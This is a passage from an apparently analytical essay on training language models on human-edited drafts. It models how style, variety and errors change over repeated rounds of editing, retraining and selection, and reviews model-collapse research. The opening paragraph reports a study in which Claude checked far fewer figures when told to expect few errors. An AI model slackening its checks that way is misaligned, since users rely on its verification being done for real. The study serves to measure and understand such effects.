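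*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that Claude checked much less when it was told to expect few errors. The researchers gave it financial summaries, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When they told it that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per summary. People may not respond to stated error rates in the same way, but Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect in physicians who saw mostly good drafts.

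Planted errors are more useful for measuring what share of errors people miss, as Biro and colleagues did. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose regular exercises of this kind for organisations whose staff use AI advice, such as hospitals, but didn't run one. A precise estimate needs many errors. If an editor misses 6 of 10, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. With 60 missed out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, so it makes sense to pool results from several editors.

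Beck's participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits but only 31% of those that broke the rules for counting emissions. A developer who plants only typing errors will therefore overestimate how often editors catch errors. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own mistakes, and before training begins, someone has to remove the ones that editors missed.

### A reserved set written from scratch

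None of these measures shows what people would have written without the draft. Finding out requires having people answer a small random sample of prompts from scratch. Their answers also serve as a test set that doesn't favour the model that wrote the drafts. If writing an answer takes twice as long as editing one, editing 10,000 answers and also writing 500 of them from scratch takes only 10% more time than editing alone.

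The sample can also correct averages. Suppose that people reviewing a model's labels find a theme in 11% of 10,000 quotes. On a random 500 of those quotes, the reviewers find it in 10%, and other people working without suggestions find it in 3%. The suggestions have added about 7 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 4%. Stolwijk and colleagues point to two similar statistical methods that combine model labels with manual ones, but caution that they work only for small to medium samples. A correction like this changes the estimate for the whole set but not the individual labels or edited answers, so it can show a developer that the training data lean towards the model, but not which sentences to remove.

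The reserved answers also have to be written without AI. Wan and Kalman excluded three participants from their unaided group who admitted using AI, but others may have used it without saying so. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, which didn't restrict AI during drafting, 46% of the students reported using it for their proposals. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) describes a check for translations supposedly made from scratch. It compares how closely a translation matches the output of the suspected system with how closely it matches the output of another good system. If the translation is much closer to the suspected system's output, the translator probably started from that system's draft. The check works only if the developer knows which system to suspect and has its output.

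## Repeated rounds of editing and retraining

A developer who has trained a model on edited responses may use the new model to write the next batch of drafts. Editors revise those drafts, the developer trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. The λ model predicts that most traits of the model's style will weaken over these rounds, even though each round trains the model partly on its own writing. It also predicts a lasting loss of variety.

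### Average style and variety

In the tenant example, with a λ of 0.6 and a from-scratch length of 160 words, a 300-word draft became an edited answer of 244 words. If training reproduces these edited answers faithfully, the next model's drafts average 244 words, and editors shorten them to 0.6 × 244 + 0.4 × 160, or about 210 words. Another round of training and editing shortens them to about 190.

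In general, if m is the model's average and h is the average of people writing from scratch, then

next m = λm + (1 − λ)h.

Subtracting h from both sides gives

next m − h = λ(m − h).

Each round multiplies the gap by λ, so a share λᵗ of it remains after t rounds.

Variety, meaning the spread among many answers to one prompt, follows a different rule. Let V be the variance in length among the model's drafts and H the variance among answers people write from scratch. If the developer hands out drafts at random, a draft's length has nothing to do with its editor's preferences, and

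next V = λ²V + (1 − λ)²H.

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.52. Even a model that starts out as varied as people therefore loses almost half of its variance in the first round. The loss stops when V no longer changes from one round to the next:

V(1 − λ²) = (1 − λ)²H, so V / H = (1 − λ) / (1 + λ).

For λ = 0.6 this is 0.4 / 1.6, or 25%.

| Round | Gap between the averages | Variance relative to people's |
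|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 8% | 25% |

A quarter of the variance means half the standard deviation, so if two thirds of people would write between 120 and 200 words, two thirds of the model's answers end up between 140 and 180. The model's original style has almost disappeared, but so have the shortest and most thorough human answers.

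The loss is smaller if drafts and editors' preferences have a correlation c. The variance then gains a term, 2λ(1 − λ)c√(VH). Writing V as s²H and solving for the point where V stops changing gives

s = [λc + √(1 − λ² + λ²c²)] / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.6, the variance settles at 39% of the human level for c = 0.3, 52% for c = 0.5 and 100% for c = 1. Pooling answers to different prompts naturally produces correlation, because models and people both write longer answers to complicated questions. Those differences between prompts survive, so the variety is lost among answers to the same prompt.

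For some properties, such as which recommendation a draft makes, an editor either keeps the model's choice or replaces it with her own, rather than blending the two. If she keeps it with probability λ, a share λ of the next model's recommendations come from the old model and the rest from people. After many rounds, nearly all come from people, in the same proportions as if people had written from scratch. Repeated editing should therefore reduce variation in length and tone much more than variation in advice.

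### Traits that persist or grow

λ varies by trait. For people editing vows and condolence letters, it was 0.77 for em dashes and about 0.9 for words such as "exploring". At those rates, 27% of the excess em dashes would remain after five rounds, compared with 59% of the excess "exploring". Over time, the model's remaining style would consist more and more of traits that editors overlook or don't mind. A trait that editors never remove has a λ of 1 and doesn't fade.

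λ may also rise from round to round. The translators studied by Zouhar and colleagues kept more of a draft when it was better, and each round should bring the drafts closer to what people would write. If λ goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, 30% of the original gap remains after four rounds, compared with 13% if λ stays at 0.6.

For a trait to grow, something has to amplify it between the edited answers and the next drafts. If training and drafting together multiply the gap by a factor g, then

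next gap = gλ × gap,

and the trait grows whenever gλ is above 1. With λ = 0.9 and g = 1.2, gλ is 1.08, so the gap grows by 8% a round and doubles in nine rounds. Without the amplification, it would have shrunk to 39% of its original size by then. With λ = 0.6, g would have to exceed 1.67.

The way a developer generates drafts can determine whether errors persist across rounds. In the Panama Canal example, where editors missed two thirds of the wrong years, sampling drafts in proportion to the model's probabilities lets the error rate keep falling, from 60% to 40%, 27% and 18%. If every draft uses the model's most likely answer, the rate stays at 67% indefinitely, because the wrong year is still the next model's most likely answer. Drafting raises the error rate from 67% to 100% each round, so g is 1.5, which exactly cancels the editors' λ of two thirds.

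Rewards can also amplify a model's habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors over several releases. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without that setting, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

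OpenAI doesn't describe any human editing of that data. A 175% rise is a factor of 2.75, so editors would have had to remove about 64% of the goblins to keep the rate level. The rise doesn't give a constant g, because much of it presumably came from the reward and would not have continued without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

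This growth probably limits itself, because editors notice a trait as it becomes common and λ falls. With g = 1.2, growth stops once editors remove a sixth of the instances. The worrying traits are those that stay hard to notice even when they are common, such as a standard order of points.

### Choosing and rewriting

Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose an answer before they edited it. Choosing can amplify a trait even when nobody writes a word. Suppose people pick one answer from a large set, and an answer with a sentence of sympathy is 1.2 times as likely to win as one without. If a share p of the model's answers contain the sentence, the share among the winners is

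1.2p / (1 + 0.2p).

Starting from 50%, the sentence appears in 86% of answers after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) summarises a general version of this result, which Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024. People are more likely to pick outputs they like more, and each new model trains only on the picks. Over repeated rounds, the average score for how much people like the outputs rises to its maximum, and the variance of the scores falls to zero. In a single round, an editor can add an answer that the model never gives, which people choosing among its outputs can't do.

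When people choose an answer and then edit it, their choices spread the sentence of sympathy and their edits remove it. If p is the current share of answers with the sentence, and editors keep it 90% of the time and never add it themselves, the next share is 0.9 × 1.2p / (1 + 0.2p). The sentence spreads while it is rare, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 is greater than 1, and settles at 40% of answers. With choice alone it would reach 100%, and if editors kept it only 60% of the time it would die out.

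The outcome also changes when people disagree about what is best. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which one of two groups' preferences, picked at random each time, decides which answer wins. If the groups want clearly different things, both kinds of answer survive, roughly in proportion to how often each group's preference decides. Suppose the smaller group's preference decides 30% of the time, and each group gives the other's favourites at most a fifth of the weight it gives its own. By the paper's formula, the smaller group's favourites end up with between 12.5% and 37.5% of the answers. If its preference decided less than a fifth of the time, the formula would no longer guarantee that they survive. Answers that are neither group's favourite disappear in either case.

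Wei and Zhang add the case of people who choose badly, including saboteurs working for a competitor. The model still improves by its users' standards if the saboteurs' preferences are positively correlated with the users', but it may not if the correlation is negative. Adding real data doesn't reliably fix this. Paid annotators, though not saboteurs, may have different tastes from the people who will use the model.

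Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study models retrained on their own outputs after a person or program accepts or rejects each one. They prove for a simple statistical model that, apart from random error, each round shrinks the distance to the verifier's own idea of the right answer by a constant factor, much as λ does. With a stricter verifier, the model reaches the same point faster. They also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own output, as judged by a program trained on 60,000 real digits. Its error score fell to 21.2, against 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

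The same limit applies to editors, since the loop converges on what they would write, including their mistakes. If a tenth of them believe that the canal opened in 1913, the error rate on that date settles at 10%.

### Models trained on their own output

Experiments have often found that repeated retraining changes a model's output even without editing, when λ is 1 and the simple model predicts no change. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small language model on 10,000 true logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They then trained a new model on the first one's output and repeated this for 50 generations. By the sixth generation every generated expression was true, and by the 39th the model produced only one expression. The number of distinct expressions stayed steady for about ten generations while the expressions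 became much more alike, so a developer who only counts duplicates would notice the problem late.

Two things missing from the λ model probably contributed. Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely expressions likelier still and so acts as a g above 1. Each generation also learned from a finite sample, which introduces random errors that later generations inherit. Editing would limit the second problem. If each round adds a random error to the average with variance v, and editors multiply what remains of earlier errors by λ, the total variance is

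v + λ²v + λ⁴v + … = v / (1 − λ²).

This is about 1.6v for λ = 0.6 and 5.3v for λ = 0.9, but it grows without limit for λ = 1.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, repeated the experiment with real text. In each of six generations, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 80 documents and was trained on 40 of them. When the 40 were picked at random, the text quickly lost variety. Picking the documents that repeated their own phrases least slowed the loss, and by the sixth generation the text had 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than with random selection. However, this filter measures repetition within a document, so it would miss a stock phrase that appears once in every answer, the kind of trace that editors tend to leave.

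Researchers disagree about how serious these results are. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider model collapse inevitable when training uses only model output, and nearly impossible to reverse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find at least eight definitions of the term in the literature, from an error that grows without limit to the disappearance of rare cases. They describe a dispute over an image model whose error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also argue that many alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each round, which large developers don't do when training on web text.

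Schaeffer and colleagues' argument concerns that early stage of training. It applies less clearly to fine-tuning on a new batch of edited drafts, where a developer may well replace the old batch. A loop that settles at 25% of human variance hasn't collapsed under their definitions based on growing error or vanishing variance, but it has lost many of its rare cases, which they regard as a real threat.

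Retraining loops that include a correction step are closer to editing. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) spent 50 rounds training a model that generates human movements from descriptions. Without correction, it began to produce movements that were unrelated to the prompt or in which a leg passed through the floor. For the correction, they used a physics simulator to replace each generated movement with the closest physically possible one. With correction, the model eventually did about as well as one trained only on real data, even when its training data had one generated movement for every real one.

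Their theory gives a stability condition with the same form as the condition for growth. The loop is stable if ρ / (1 + γ) is below 1, where ρ is how much an uncorrected round magnifies an error and γ is the strength of the correction. The correction leaves a share 1 / (1 + γ) of the model's distribution unchanged, so this share corresponds to λ and ρ corresponds to g. In the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees stability for up to 1 / (1 + λ) generated examples per real one, which is 50 per 100 without correction (λ = 1), about 62 with λ = 0.6, and 100 with perfect correction (λ = 0). The simulator's success at 100 per 100 suggests that the guarantee is conservative.

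A simulator corrects errors more consistently than a human editor, who may tire or accept a leg through the floor as "not completely wrong", but it doesn't correct style. The other loops used filters, scoring programs or no correction at all. None of these experiments had people rewrite a model's drafts between rounds, so they support parts of the λ model without testing it as a whole.

Developers may also train on drafts from each other's models. If a trait grows by a factor of 1.08 in one developer's round and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in the other's, each pair of rounds multiplies it by about 0.97, so it slowly fades. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derive a condition of this kind for networks of models. They also find that sharing output makes the models more alike, so a second model's drafts would become less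 independent of the first's over time.

### Adding answers written from scratch

Fresh human answers weaken both effects. If people write a share f of each round's training answers from scratch, the gap shrinks or grows by a factor of (1 − f)gλ. In the example where gλ is 1.08, any f above 7.4% stops the trait from growing. The variance settles at

V / H = [f + (1 − f)(1 − λ)²] / [1 − (1 − f)λ²].

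When λ = 0.6, writing a tenth of the answers from scratch raises it from 25% of the human level to 36%, and writing a quarter from scratch raises it to 51%.

Briesch and colleagues found a similar benefit without editors. In a version of their experiment where the dataset kept growing, variety fell by about 36% over 50 generations when at most 1% of each addition was fresh data, and by about 11% when 25% was. They concluded that fresh data slows the decline but can't stop it. The λ model predicts a better outcome because its editors add some human judgement every round.

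Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, offer a reason for more pessimism. In their model, people know what they want and decide how much effort to spend conveying it to an AI through prompts and edits. The AI returns a weighted average of what they conveyed and its default answer. The weight on the default is

u / (u + V),

where u is the noise in the person's message and V is the variance the AI expects among people. With u = 1.5 and V = 1, the weight is 0.6. If the next AI trains on the results and expects a variance of only 0.25, the same message gets a weight of 0.86. The default gains influence as variety shrinks, so there need not be a floor like the 25% above. If everyone uses the AI and tastes have a limited range, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds.

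In their model, the option of working without the AI prevents this. As the AI's answers become more uniform, people with unusual tastes find it easier to do the work themselves. Their work enters the next round of training and variety recovers, sometimes in cycles. People hired to edit drafts usually lack this option. Paying them to start over when they dislike a draft would restore some of the missing variety, probably the most unusual part. In simulations by Castro and colleagues, adding the most distinctive human data was especially effective.

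### Changes in people's own writing

So far, h has stayed fixed, but people who read and edit model text all day may start to write like it. Suppose that in each round people's from-scratch average moves a share δ of the way towards the model's. The gap then shrinks by a factor of λ − δ, faster than before, but partly because people are moving. The two averages meet at

δ / (1 − λ + δ)

of the distance from people's original average to the model's. With δ = 0.1, that is a fifth of the way for λ = 0.6 and half of the way for λ = 0.9. In the tenant example, λ = 0.6 would leave both people and the model writing 188 words, and a developer who compared them would conclude that the model's style had vanished.

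Briesch and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 on the influence of language models on academic writing. Changes in published papers can't give a value for δ, though, because some authors will have used a model to write the text. The experiments on writing assistants by Bhat and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He isolate people's own words better, but they cover only a single session, so they can't show whether any influence lasts.

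A developer who already collects a from-scratch sample in every round could measure δ at little extra cost by reusing some of the same prompts in each round and having both people who edit drafts for a living and people who don't answer them. If only the editors' answers move towards the model's, editing is the likely cause. If both groups' answers move, the influence comes from somewhere else, and only answers collected before the loop began can show how far the human average has shifted.
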